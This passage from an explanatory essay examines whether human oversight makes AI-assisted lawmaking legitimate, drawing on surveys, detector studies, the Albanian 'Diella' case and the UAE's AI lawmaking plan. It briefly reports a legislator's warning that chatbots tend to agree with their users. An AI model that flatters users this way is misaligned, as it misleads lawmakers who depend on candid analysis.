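# Human oversight and the legitimacy of AI-assisted lawmaking

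## How is AI used to make law, and what is human oversight meant to add?

AI-assisted lawmaking is the use of artificial intelligence to research, draft, amend, summarise or justify statutes and regulations that humans then formally adopt. The tool is usually a large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which learns from large amounts of text and generates new text in reply to instructions. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* recounts that in 2023 the California congressman Ted Lieu had ChatGPT write a resolution for the US House of Representatives and called it the first piece of federal legislation by an AI. Legislators, their aides and government officials in many countries now use such tools for ordinary work, often without announcing it.

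Human oversight means review of AI output by a person with the power to change or reject it. Politicians who defend their use of AI tend to cite this oversight. One British MP argued, according to PoliticsHome, that AI is acceptable if "a human always has the final say on what goes out the door". The Italian Senate made a similar argument in COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, a 2026 survey by the conference of EU-affairs committees in Europe's parliaments. It answered that human responsibility must be clear because nobody can delegate parliamentary decisions to machines.

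Human reviewers are meant to correct the AI's mistakes. If a model drafts a US spending bill and defines "state" as the fifty states, Washington D.C. and the tribal nations may drop out of the programme. A drafting lawyer would probably catch this error. The example comes from congressional drafting circles, via Politico and Realtid's *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel*. Reviewers are also meant to supply political judgement about what the law should do, and to be people whom others can question and punish if it turns out badly. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, asks for systems in which "someone that can be held accountable" did a given thing at a given time.

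### Who decides on a statute, and who on a regulation

In the United States a member introduces a bill, committees revise it, both chambers vote on the same text, and the president signs or vetoes it. In Britain government lawyers draft most of the bills that become law, the Commons and the Lords debate and amend them, and the monarch's assent is a formality. The formal decision lies mainly with the members who vote, but few of them write any of the text. Staff, departments, drafting lawyers and lobbyists were writing it long before chatbots existed. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that interns aged about twenty write a lot of American legislation, and that AI might do better than some of them.

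A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under powers a statute gives it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US federal agency generally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, considers them, and issues a final rule with a statement of its reasons. The agency's head, or an official the head has authorized, makes the formal decision.

Legislators ordinarily have no legal duty to explain why they voted for a bill, but agencies have a duty to give reasons for their rules. An agency must reason from the evidence to its decision and explain that reasoning, and a court can strike down the rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if it did not. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned Stokel-Walker that casual use of AI could expose regulations to that kind of challenge.

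### What an LLM can do at each stage

AI assists with a decision when a person considers its output and then makes the choice. If nobody makes the choice afterwards, the output settles the matter and AI has taken over the decision. Monica Palmirani and colleagues at the University of Bologna found in December 2024 that AI only assisted in every documented parliamentary use, mostly with secondary tasks, according to Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. That is true of the formal decision, but AI can take over smaller decisions earlier in the process without anyone intending it.

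Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House of Representatives, told McQue that she used LLMs in her research to compare how other states protect the data they hold. The search turned up a California statute. She asked a digital-rights group about it, then introduced a bill based on it. She chose the bill, but the LLM influenced which options she saw. She also warned that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is a risk for legislators because they are often building a case for something.

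An LLM can draft statutory language from a short instruction, suggest changes to a clause, or check a text against a drafting manual. The Italian Chamber of Deputies backs a project to do this kind of checking. Some agencies have gone further. In July 2025, Virginia's governor ordered all state agencies to use an AI product to find regulations they could trim, and the US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for its rules. In the US House, aides and outside groups now bring AI-written bill text to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn policy ideas into legal language. Realtid cites a person who has advised the office as saying that these lawyers often spend longer repairing such text than they would writing it from scratch.

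AI can also catch human errors. Stokel-Walker reports that a member of the public in Estonia built an AI error-finder that flagged a flaw human drafters had missed in legislation on online casinos. The flaw was costing the state about €2 million a month in tax.

*Consultation.* Britain's government uses a tool called Consult to sort public submissions by theme. The government told Stokel-Walker that, for a review of the water sector, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours at a cost of £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. That is about a second and a half per response, so the experts can have checked at most the themes and a sample. If the tool missed an objection that only a few dozen people raised, a minister who reads the themes would never know about it, and nobody would have decided to leave it out. The same technology makes it easy to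 flood a consultation with machine-written comments, which Calo fears will crowd out those from the people a rule affects.

Members can table thousands of amendments, sometimes only to delay. COSAC reports that the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and spot overlaps, and that both French chambers use it to sort and classify them. If a committee then debates only one amendment from each group, it relies on the software to have correctly identified the others as the same.

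*Vote or signature.* Humans still cast the votes and sign the regulations, but an LLM can write the speech for a bill and the summary that a busy member reads before voting on it. Priestley uses one to summarize long bills in a few sentences for colleagues whose support she wants. In June 2026 the office of Florida congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna released a summary of an amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded:", and she admitted that her staff had not edited the text.

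*Publication.* AI could help people find and understand laws. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office has tested it for first drafts of the clause-by-clause notes that accompany a bill, and the European Commission has sought suppliers for multilingual chatbots to guide users through their duties under two EU digital laws. A wrong explanation may change how people respond to a law, even though it doesn't change the law itself.

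Human control over these uses takes two forms. In the stricter form, which engineers call a human "in the loop", an output has no effect until a person approves it. In the looser form, a human "on the loop", the output takes effect unless a person monitoring the system steps in. Formal adoption of a law always has a human in the loop, since a bill that nobody votes for fails. Much of the earlier work, such as tagging bills, sorting amendments and answering citizens' questions, can easily end up with a human only on the loop. The gap between the two forms will widen with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Officials from 23 parliaments who met in Rome in May 2026 recommended that parliaments have in-the-loop controls in place before deploying agents, according to the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026).

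### How far use has spread

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, surveys their technology every few years. Its *World e-Parliament Report 2024* (2024) draws on answers from 115 parliaments or chambers in 86 countries and from supranational parliaments. Only 3% used AI to draft bills or manage amendments, and 29% used it for any purpose, mostly transcription (20%), cybersecurity (15%) and translation (10%). Bar-Siman-Tov compares the 29% with earlier editions, which found a single case in 2016 and 10% of parliaments experimenting with AI in 2020. In the 2024 survey, another 27% planned to use AI for core legislative work.

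Those figures are now out of date. Preliminary data for the 2026 edition, which the IPU has scheduled for October 2026, put the share of parliaments that report using AI at 88%. This is comparable to the earlier 29%, since both count any use, including transcribing debates. There is no new figure yet for drafting and amendments. COSAC's survey gives a partial view for Europe. Of 30 chambers that described their tools, 18 used them to draft or summarise documents, a category that includes memos and minutes as well as bills, and five used them to analyse legislative proposals.

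Surveys of institutions also miss how members and staff use AI on their own accounts. The officials in Rome said much of the AI use in their parliaments was informal and undeclared. To detect such use, researchers and journalists have begun to test the texts themselves.

In the preprint *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) examined 4,209 written statements from the British parliament and 13,565 Swedish motions, which are members' proposals to the Riksdag. For each language, they trained a classifier on 1,400 texts that predate public chatbots and 1,400 that LLMs wrote from summaries of those texts. The classifier gives every word and word pair a weight, adds the weights, and labels the passage as LLM-generated if the sum is positive. The team ran it on whole documents and then on single paragraphs, flagging a document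 if it confidently classified any one paragraph as LLM-generated.

| Britain | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged | Sweden | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
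| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2025–26 | 6.47% | 9.43% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.12% | 15.45% | | | |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so almost everything the classifier flagged in 2021 (the first row) is a false alarm. This gives the British paragraph test a baseline error rate of 2.35%. The share of paragraphs it flagged rose by more than a percentage point in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month, so part of the later rise may be due to chance or drift in official prose. A rise to 15% is too large to explain this way. The whole-text test has almost no false alarms, but by rough arithmetic it flagged only one or two British statements a year until 2025, and the jump in 2026 is based on four months of data and probably fewer than ten statements. The Swedish rise is steadier and based on far more texts. None of the documents mentioned the use of an LLM, although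 the IPU's voluntary guidelines recommend labels.

The Economist ran Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on British parliamentary debates and reported in September 2026 that AI had drafted one in ten of the words, up from near zero in 2024. More than half of MPs barely use AI for speeches, but the detector flagged three-quarters of one MP's contributions. It rarely flagged ministers and party leaders, who have speechwriters. It flagged members of the Australian and Canadian parliaments at three times the British rate.

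In the Netherlands, the newsrooms Investico and De Groene Amsterdammer used the same tool and found that 68 members of the 150-seat lower house had delivered largely AI-generated speeches since 1 January 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *68 Tweede Kamerleden spreken AI-teksten uit in debat, dit zijn de veelplegers*.

The evidence of AI use in bills themselves is much thinner. The Economist mentions an analysis in which one-third of the laws proposed in Norway's legislature contained AI text. It reports this in one sentence, with no author, method or error rate, and "contained" could mean a paragraph of background. If the figure is correct, it is the most important of these figures because it is the only one about proposed law.

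False positives are probably a smaller problem with such detectors than working out what a correct detection means. Pangram's makers claim one false positive in 24,000, and the tool flags very few speeches from before ChatGPT. According to Qazinform's *AI in parliament?*, all the Dutch members whom the journalists identified acknowledged using AI, but said that they had mainly used it to improve sentences, shorten texts or refine arguments. A detector cannot distinguish such a speech from one the model composed from a single line of instruction. In Mediafax's *Politicienii folosesc inteligența artificială pentru discursuri și legi fără să spună alegătorilor*, Jan Riise, a Swedish Green MP, draws the line between using AI for research and asking it to write an entire proposal. Detectors cannot identify the research use, so a member who takes the whole idea of a bill from a chatbot and writes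 it up in her own words will pass every test. Detection rates measure machine-written prose, and give little indication of who made the choices or whether anyone checked them.

### What it means for a law to be legitimate

People who call a law legitimate may mean any of three things. A law has *legal validity* if the right body adopted it through the right procedure. *Normative legitimacy* gives a lawmaker the right to rule and citizens a reason to comply. *Perceived legitimacy* is citizens' belief that a law or lawmaker is rightful, which pollsters can measure.

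A law can be valid and widely perceived as legitimate without having a clear claim on everyone's obedience. Around 1900 the southern states of the US stripped most Black citizens of the vote, and their legislatures passed statutes that segregated trains and schools. The statutes were valid, and courts enforced them for decades. They also had perceived legitimacy among the people who could vote, since many white residents thought them rightful. But the citizens they burdened most had no say in them and were denied equal treatment under them, and it is hard to see what claim such laws had on those citizens' obedience.

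Using AI to draft a law mostly does not affect the law's validity. McQue notes that no rule requires a human to draft legislative text, so a bill written by a chatbot becomes law by the same vote as any other. The main exception is an agency's duty to give reasons. Perceived legitimacy is more easily affected. News that a chatbot wrote a law, as happened in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre in 2023, can change what citizens think of the law without changing its validity. Polling for The Economist by the consultancy Public First found that British voters strongly disapprove of politicians using AI to write, especially for speeches, followed by policy papers. The same voters do not mind when marketers or teachers use it to write. Such polls can show what voters believe, but not whether they are right, which is a question of normative legitimacy.

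Political scientists distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, separated *input legitimacy*, which a government earns by letting the people have their say, from *output legitimacy*, which it earns by solving their problems well. Between these, Vivien Schmidt added "throughput", which can be called *process legitimacy* and depends on whether institutions work openly and fairly and whether someone answers for what they do.

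AI can do damage at each point. Fake comments distort the input, undisclosed AI drafting makes the process less transparent, and a bad definition of "state" makes the output worse. AI may also help. Bar-Siman-Tov reports that the Polish legal scholars Michał Araszkiewicz and Monika Florczak-Wątor argue that AI support for drafters is a constitutional imperative, because it removes inconsistencies and ambiguities that people leave in. Human oversight mainly affects the process, and affects the output only as far as the reviewer catches mistakes. It adds little to the input unless the reviewer is elected or answers to someone who is.

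### Necessary, sufficient, or both

The idea that human oversight is what makes AI-assisted law legitimate contains two claims, and they need different evidence.

On the *necessary version*, an AI-assisted law is legitimate only if an accountable human has reviewed it and taken responsibility for the decision. Refuting this would require an example of a law that has a real claim on citizens' obedience even though no such person has done so, perhaps because the citizens approved the procedure in advance or because the results are so good.

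The *sufficient version* holds that review by an accountable human is enough to make a law legitimate. Taken literally, this is false even without AI, since people wrote, debated and adopted every word of the segregation statutes. A narrower version is worth testing: that oversight restores any legitimacy lost by using AI, so that the law is no less legitimate than if people had written it unaided. This could fail with the British consultation tool, because an official may read the AI's summary carefully and approve a rule in good faith without being able to see an objection that the summary left out.

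The plausibility of both versions also depends on what counts as oversight. *Formal sign-off* is approval by a person who has the authority to reject a text but has not examined it enough to judge it. *Meaningful oversight* requires that the reviewer have the knowledge, time, authority and motive to change the result. If formal sign-off is enough, every statute already meets the necessary condition, because somebody voted for it, and the sufficient version becomes very hard to believe. Requiring meaningful oversight makes the sufficient version much more credible, but the necessary version then implies that some laws made without AI are illegitimate, since legislators have always voted for bills they had not read.

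## Why should accountable humans answer for every law?

The arguments for the necessary version come from theories of public power that mostly predate LLMs. Some concern where a lawmaker's power comes from, and others what a lawmaker owes people after using it. All of them are reasons to keep humans in charge of lawmaking, but it is less clear that they are reasons for anyone to check a draft.

### Power that comes from the people

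The authorisation argument holds that public power belongs to the people, so a person may use it only if the people gave it to her, by electing her or through someone they elected. Nobody has given an AI system such a mandate. A text therefore becomes law legitimately only if people who have a mandate decide that it should.

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, provides that all state authority comes from the people. The Federal Constitutional Court takes this to require an unbroken "chain of legitimation" from the citizens to anyone who exercises that authority. Citizens elect the Bundestag, the Bundestag elects the chancellor, the chancellor picks the ministers, and the ministers appoint officials. The court also looks at how the content of official decisions is tied to the people's wishes. Officials must follow statutes and their minister's instructions, and the minister answers to parliament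 for what they do. A strong tie of one kind can partly make up for a weak tie of the other. For example, no minister may tell a judge how to decide a case, but the judge is validly appointed and must apply the statutes.

In 1995 the court applied this doctrine to a state law in Schleswig-Holstein that gave public employees' councils a say in the internal running of government and sent disputes to a conciliation board. The court held that an official answerable to parliament must have the last word on any measure that significantly affects the government's public duties. The board could not have the last word on such measures, even though all its members were human, because they lacked the right kind of mandate. By the same reasoning, a minister could not bind herself in advance to sign whatever a model writes. She could still let it write a draft, since the court's test applies only to official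 acts that decide something.

In *Constitutional Opportunities and Risks of AI in the law-making process*, Bresciani and Palmirani (2024) similarly argue that using AI to make decisions for members of parliament would probably conflict with the constitutional principles that a parliament may not give away its lawmaking power and that its members have a free mandate, meaning nobody else can dictate their votes. They think AI that only assists members is much less of a problem than commonly believed, because parliaments already rely on human experts.

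The authorisation argument is weaker against a machine that parliament has authorised. In 2002 the German court accepted water boards in North Rhine-Westphalia, although the chain did not reach everyone who ran them, because a statute defined the boards' tasks and officials with a mandate supervised them. Legislatures also hand some decisions to formulas. US Social Security benefits have risen automatically with prices since 1975, and few people would say that an increase lacks authority because Congress did not vote on it. If a parliament can authorise a formula, it can arguably authorise a model too.

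One answer is that Congress knew what the formula would do, whereas nobody can say beforehand what text an LLM will write. A parliament that gave an LLM's output legal force would be approving laws without knowing their content. But statutes often give human agencies broad discretion too. That discretion is tolerable, if at all, because Congress can summon the head of the agency and the president can usually fire her. The authorisation argument therefore depends on accountability.

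### Someone whom others can question and punish

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave an influential definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A British minister's main forum is parliament, a US agency's forums include Congress and the courts, and legislators answer to the voters. The argument for human lawmakers is that power over other people is legitimate only if its holder is accountable for it, and an AI system cannot be accountable, so it may not hold lawmaking power.

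An LLM can supply some of what Bovens lists. It can justify any clause and answer as many questions as a committee asks, and the committee can judge the answers. But an LLM does not owe anyone an explanation, and it has nothing to lose. A member of Congress who expects voters to punish her for a bad law has a reason to avoid passing one. Retraining a model after a bad draft could be called a kind of sanction, since training rewards some outputs over others, but the developer controls it rather than the forum. If a transport rule drafted with Gemini goes wrong, Congress can call the transport secretary to a hearing, but it depends on Google to change Gemini.

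The argument needs more than the fact that AI systems aren't human, because companies aren't human either and Bovens counts organisations among the actors that can be held accountable. A court can fine a company, and its shareholders can replace the directors. Perhaps the law could give AI systems a similar standing. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause, but the Commission did not take up the idea. A robot with money or insurance could compensate accident victims, but that would do little for citizens who want to get rid of a bad lawmaker. They could in principle vote to switch an AI lawmaker off, which would protect them from its next law. But the prospect of that vote would not give the AI the reason a politician has to write a better law now.

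### Can a system hold an office?

Albania appeared to test this principle in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system, Diella, as a member of his cabinet. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. The government wanted it to help reduce corruption in public tenders. Albania's Council of Ministers proposes bills and issues binding decisions, so a system that really held a minister's office would share in making law, even though work on tenders isn't lawmaking.

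Albania's constitution requires ministers to be citizens, over 18 and mentally competent, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that the constitutional meaning of "minister" is inseparable from a physical person: "A minister is accountable to citizens — something no algorithm can be." In parliament, the opposition leader, Sali Berisha, asked who would control Diella, the virtual minister, according to Channels TV. Thirty-nine members of his party then petitioned the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that mentioned Diella.

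The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, and the decrees remain in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026). It published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found that the decrees were addressed only to the prime minister and made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. They created no new office and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review them as it would a law. It also found that the petitioners lacked standing to bring a dispute about the powers of different institutions.

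The court called Diella a platform for processing tender data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the Council of Ministers. In a passage quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court considered both of the usual ways to bear legal responsibility. It found that Diella is not a natural person and lacks the organisation, assets and independent responsibility that a ministry has as a legal person.

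So in law Diella holds no office, and the prime minister has the responsibilities that the decrees describe. But while the case was pending, the Council of Ministers' website described Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reproduces the text. When the actor Anila Bisha sued over the use of her face and voice for Diella, the defendants were the Council of Ministers and a state-owned company, according to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026).

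The court found that nobody had appointed Diella, so it did not have to decide whether anyone could. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have decided the question. *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that they argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that the government could not excuse the title as a matter of image. This is essentially the accountability argument, and it leaves open what a minister who bears that responsibility must do.

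### Who is to blame for a clause nobody foresaw?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines which learn may leave nobody to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can know and control how it will behave.
2. Once a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its user can fully predict or control its behaviour.
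3. So there will be harms for which nobody is responsible, unless people stop using such machines.

In the spending bill, the AI-written definition of "state" leaves out Washington, D.C. Neither the developer nor the aide who typed the instruction foresaw the error. If Matthias is right, people in D.C. may lose money without anyone having wronged them.

The responsibility gap is narrower for AI-drafted laws than for self-driving cars, because a draft does nothing until people adopt it. They can read it first, and if they miss an obvious error, they are at fault for not reading it properly. This doesn't apply to errors that a careful reader would also have missed. LLMs may make such errors more common or harder to trace, but people make them too. According to *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* on Schneier on Security, a single typo in a 900-page statute nearly brought down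 the US health reforms in 2015.

Other philosophers question whether the gap follows from the technology. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that it depends on human choices, since people can settle in advance who will be responsible for a machine. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separated blame from other kinds of responsibility, including the public accountability of officials. A minister can be obliged to explain a clause to parliament even when nobody deserves blame for it.

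Maximilian Kiener argued in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) that a person can make herself answerable for harm an AI system caused simply by taking responsibility for it, even after the event. On his view, she then owes an explanation but does not become a fit target for blame or punishment. Politicians do something similar when they take responsibility for a failure in their department.

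According to these replies, the gap is a reason to name a responsible person beforehand rather than a reason not to use AI. But if the wrong person is named, the blame may fall on a junior reviewer who had no real power over the text. A person can also accept responsibility for a law without having read it.

### What lawmakers owe the public

John Danaher, another philosopher, was more concerned with the people who live under decisions than with finding someone to blame. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he used "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and constrain decisions. He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand them. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, even if it improves the results, and so threatens legitimacy. He modelled this argument on an older objection to rule by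 experts, that knowing the right answer does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it.

His argument applies much better to some uses of AI than to others. If an algorithm decides who gets a benefit, the claimant may have no way to find out why it refused her. A statute is public, so she can read it and campaign against it, whoever wrote the first draft. An AI-drafted statute may be hard to understand, but so are tax codes written by humans. The argument is stronger for earlier stages of lawmaking, such as when software sorts consultation responses or groups amendments, because few citizens will see what the software set aside.

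Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argued in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that people may hold power over others only if they use it legitimately and have the authority to do so. Under his publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to determine that both conditions hold. They can do this only if those in power can explain how they reach decisions, including how they use computer systems. Lazar thought those in power owed such explanations to the whole community, as well as to the individuals a decision harms.

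Lazar's requirement is a direct objection to undisclosed use. If a minister uses an LLM to summarise objections to a rule and doesn't mention it, citizens cannot judge whether she considered the objections fairly. But disclosure and a good explanation would seem to meet the requirement, so it does not obviously require a human to have written the text or checked every line.

Another argument is that participation is valuable in itself. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, reviewed projects that use LLMs to summarise opinions, find agreement or stand in for voters. In one experiment GPT-4 helped to generate policy statements, and 84% of participants said that the one assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". Even if LLMs can predict people's views this well, Lazar and Manuali would keep them well away from formal democratic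 decisions. They argue that some parts of the democratic process have value apart from their results, and that people with conflicting interests need fair and transparent procedures to settle their disagreements. For example, a voter could still object if a neighbour cast her ballot for her, even if the neighbour guessed her choice correctly.

They are less hostile to LLMs elsewhere. They think LLMs can strengthen public debate outside government, and they concede that civil servants' summaries of consultations are probably biased and incomplete too. They are therefore defending people's right to take part in decisions more than any particular way of preparing those decisions.

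### Answering for a law without having checked it

The most serious objection is that a person can be responsible for a law because of the office she holds, whether or not she checked anything. This is ordinary in government, and an English court accepted it in the *Carltona* case of 1943. A food company had complained that an official ordered the wartime seizure of its factory without the responsible minister ever considering the matter. The court held that ministers could not personally attend to everything done in their name. The official's decision counted as the minister's, and the minister answered for it to Parliament.

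Legislators have even more freedom. Bresciani and Palmirani consider the extreme case of a member of parliament who relies on AI unconditionally. They regard this as a political choice, so long as the member remains legally free to choose otherwise. Except in rare cases where a court reviews the facts behind a law, the only sanctions are political, such as being voted out. On this view, the member is fully accountable even for a bill she hasn't read.

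If the objection succeeds, formal sign-off satisfies most of the arguments above. A minister who signs an unread regulation still has her mandate, parliament can still dismiss her, and it is clear who is responsible. The Albanian court also seems to have distinguished responsibility from oversight. It held that responsibility for work done through AI always stays with the body or official that has the legal power, and listed human oversight as a further safeguard institutions must provide.

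Defenders of oversight can reply that Bovens's definition of accountability requires the actor to explain and justify what it did, as well as face the consequences. A minister who does not know why a clause is there can apologise for it but cannot justify it. In her admission about her office's unedited summary, Congresswoman Luna explained how the mistake happened but did not show that the summary was accurate.

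British practice after the Crichel Down affair of 1954 supports the reply. Officials had mishandled farmland that the state had bought before the war, a public inquiry criticised them, and the minister of agriculture resigned. In the debate afterwards, the home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, said that a minister need not defend an official's wrongdoing if he disapproved of it and had not known about it. But the minister was still responsible to Parliament for what had gone wrong, and had to explain what had happened. Such an explanation was possible because the inquiry could question the officials and read their files.

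The minister doesn't need to have read the draft herself, since she can rely on officials who understand it. But they need to be able to explain the law before it takes effect, because it binds people from that day, and an explanation first put together after a complaint may defend a choice that nobody made. Reading out a justification that the model wrote isn't enough either, because the minister won't be able to answer the first follow-up question unless one of her officials has understood the clause.

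The objection therefore shows that whoever answers for a law need not have checked it personally, but it does not justify a process in which everyone signs off without understanding the text. If accountability includes explanation, at least one person whom the office-holder can question must have understood the text before it became law. For regulations, the duty to give reasons supports this requirement. Legislators have no such duty, and whether they must also have intended what they enacted is a separate dispute. If their voters are content with members who cannot explain their own bills, this reply shows only that those voters are accepting less accountability than they could have.

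The prospect of punishment may also encourage checking, because a minister who expects to lose her job over a bad clause has a motive to make someone read it. This works only if people discover the errors while she is still in office and trace them to her, which is far from certain with a long statute whose effects take years to appear.

### Human control without voters

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) offers a test of the claim that review by an accountable human is enough. On 14 April 2025 it announced a plan to use AI to write new laws and revise existing ones, under a new Regulatory Intelligence Office. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai and the UAE's prime minister, said it would make lawmaking "faster and more precise", according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). The government expected to issue legislation up to 70% faster. The system would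 track the effects of laws through court judgments and public services, and suggest updates.

On paper, the plan gives humans firm control. The government's legislation portal described AI as a supporting tool and said that human legislators would approve and issue regulations (UAE Legislation, *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem*, 2025). A government white paper of January 2026 set out a framework called "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop", in which humans decide at every critical point (UAE Legislation, *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper*, 2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the white paper also put clear and coherent legislation ahead of faster law, which is in tension with the promise of speed. The secretary-general of the cabinet, Maryam Al Hammadi, said that responsibility and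 authority "must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). The government was still developing the system at that point, so these statements describe a design, and there is little practice to compare them with.

Even if the process works as the UAE government describes, and competent lawyers read each draft, have time to change it, and send it to a named minister for approval, the law still has no mandate from the people it binds. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) reports that the country bans political parties and holds limited elections only for an advisory body, and that seven hereditary rulers ultimately hold all executive, legislative and judicial authority. Most residents are not citizens.

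The UAE has accountability of a kind, since officials answer to ministers and ministers to the rulers. Bovens's definition would count this, because it doesn't specify who the forum must be. But the people subject to the law cannot question the rulers in any forum with the power to remove them. *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* (2025), by the Dubai-based firm BSA Law, calls human lawmakers the "source of legitimacy" and never mentions voters. According to the authorisation argument, this is a mistake, because lawmakers can pass on only the authority that others have given them. Someone could still defend the UAE's laws by pointing to good results, but then the laws' legitimacy would depend on those results, and the human reviewer would matter only for improving them.

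The narrower version, that oversight restores any legitimacy that using AI took away, is easier to defend in this case. The UAE's laws had no electoral mandate before 2025, so AI could not remove one. If the rulers and their officials control the new process as fully as they controlled the old one, the laws are about as legitimate as they were before.

Schneier on Security argues that the main danger of AI in lawmaking is that powerful people will use it for their own ends. A ruler could have it write detailed provisions for thousands of special cases, each matching his preferences, and hide some of them in the text. More careful review by his own staff would catch places where the model had failed to do what he wanted, so the law would follow his wishes more closely without giving anyone else more say in it. The plan does promise interactive platforms where the public can comment on legislation.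 These could give residents some influence over a draft, but no power to remove the people who decide whether to act on their comments.

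## Must lawmakers write or understand the laws they pass?

A person can answer for a law she never checked, as long as someone she can question has understood it. But some philosophers of law hold that a statute has the legislature's authority only because the legislature meant to enact it, so legislators must also make the text their own. Philosophers disagreed about what this requires long before ChatGPT, because members of large assemblies rarely write the bills they pass and often don't read them.

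### What a legislator intends when she votes

Joseph Raz argued in *Intention in Interpretation* (1996) that it makes no sense to give people the power to make law unless the law they make is the law they intend. Otherwise it would not matter who held that power, and voters who replaced a conservative parliament with a socialist one would have no reason to expect different statutes.

Most legislation would fail a strict requirement that lawmakers understand what they pass, since few members know every clause of the bills they vote for. Raz answered that a minimal intention is enough. A legislator must intend to enact the text in front of her, with the meaning such a text ordinarily has in her legal culture. She then knows that she is making law and how to find out which law, by reading the bill or asking someone who understands how courts will read it. Similarly, a tenant who signs a lease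 without reading it is bound by its terms, which seems fair because she could have read them first.

Raz's minimal intention does not depend on who wrote the bill, so a member can intend to enact one written by a colleague, a lobbyist or a chatbot. But she must have a real chance to find out what the bill means, which she may not have if it arrives an hour before the vote.

Even this modest intention can be hard to find in practice. *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* reports that members of the German parliament receive written voting instructions from their party leaders. They often know only the general topic of bills outside their own field. A well-known colleague stands by the yes or no ballot box to show them where to go, and some still confuse one bill with another. The article treats this as a sensible division of labour. It concludes that lawyers ascribe a shared intention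 to each member because she voted, as the law does in other areas, rather than discovering one in the members' heads.

The same article argues that if a legislature could have no intentions, its statutes would have only the formal legitimacy of having passed through a procedure, and nothing would connect their content to the people voters chose. It compares such statutes to bones that fall in a pattern during a shaman's ritual, though the shaman claims to be able to read the bones.

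A minimal intention also gives courts little basis for correcting a faulty text. Suppose Congress passes the spending bill whose AI-written definition of "state" leaves out Washington, D.C. A judge may want to say that Congress obviously meant to include it. Goldsworthy (2021), in *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism*, points out that a judge who thinks legislatures intend only to enact texts cannot say this. Without some further intention, the court has nothing to restore when it corrects a slip or uses a law's purpose to settle an ambiguity. *Beyond Legislative Intent* argues that background norms and conventions can give a text implied meanings without any appeal to legislative intent. If courts have a settled practice of correcting obvious slips, they could correct a model's slips too. But the omission of D.C. might have been deliberate, and the conventions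 of language won't show whether it was.

### A plan, or the result of a vote

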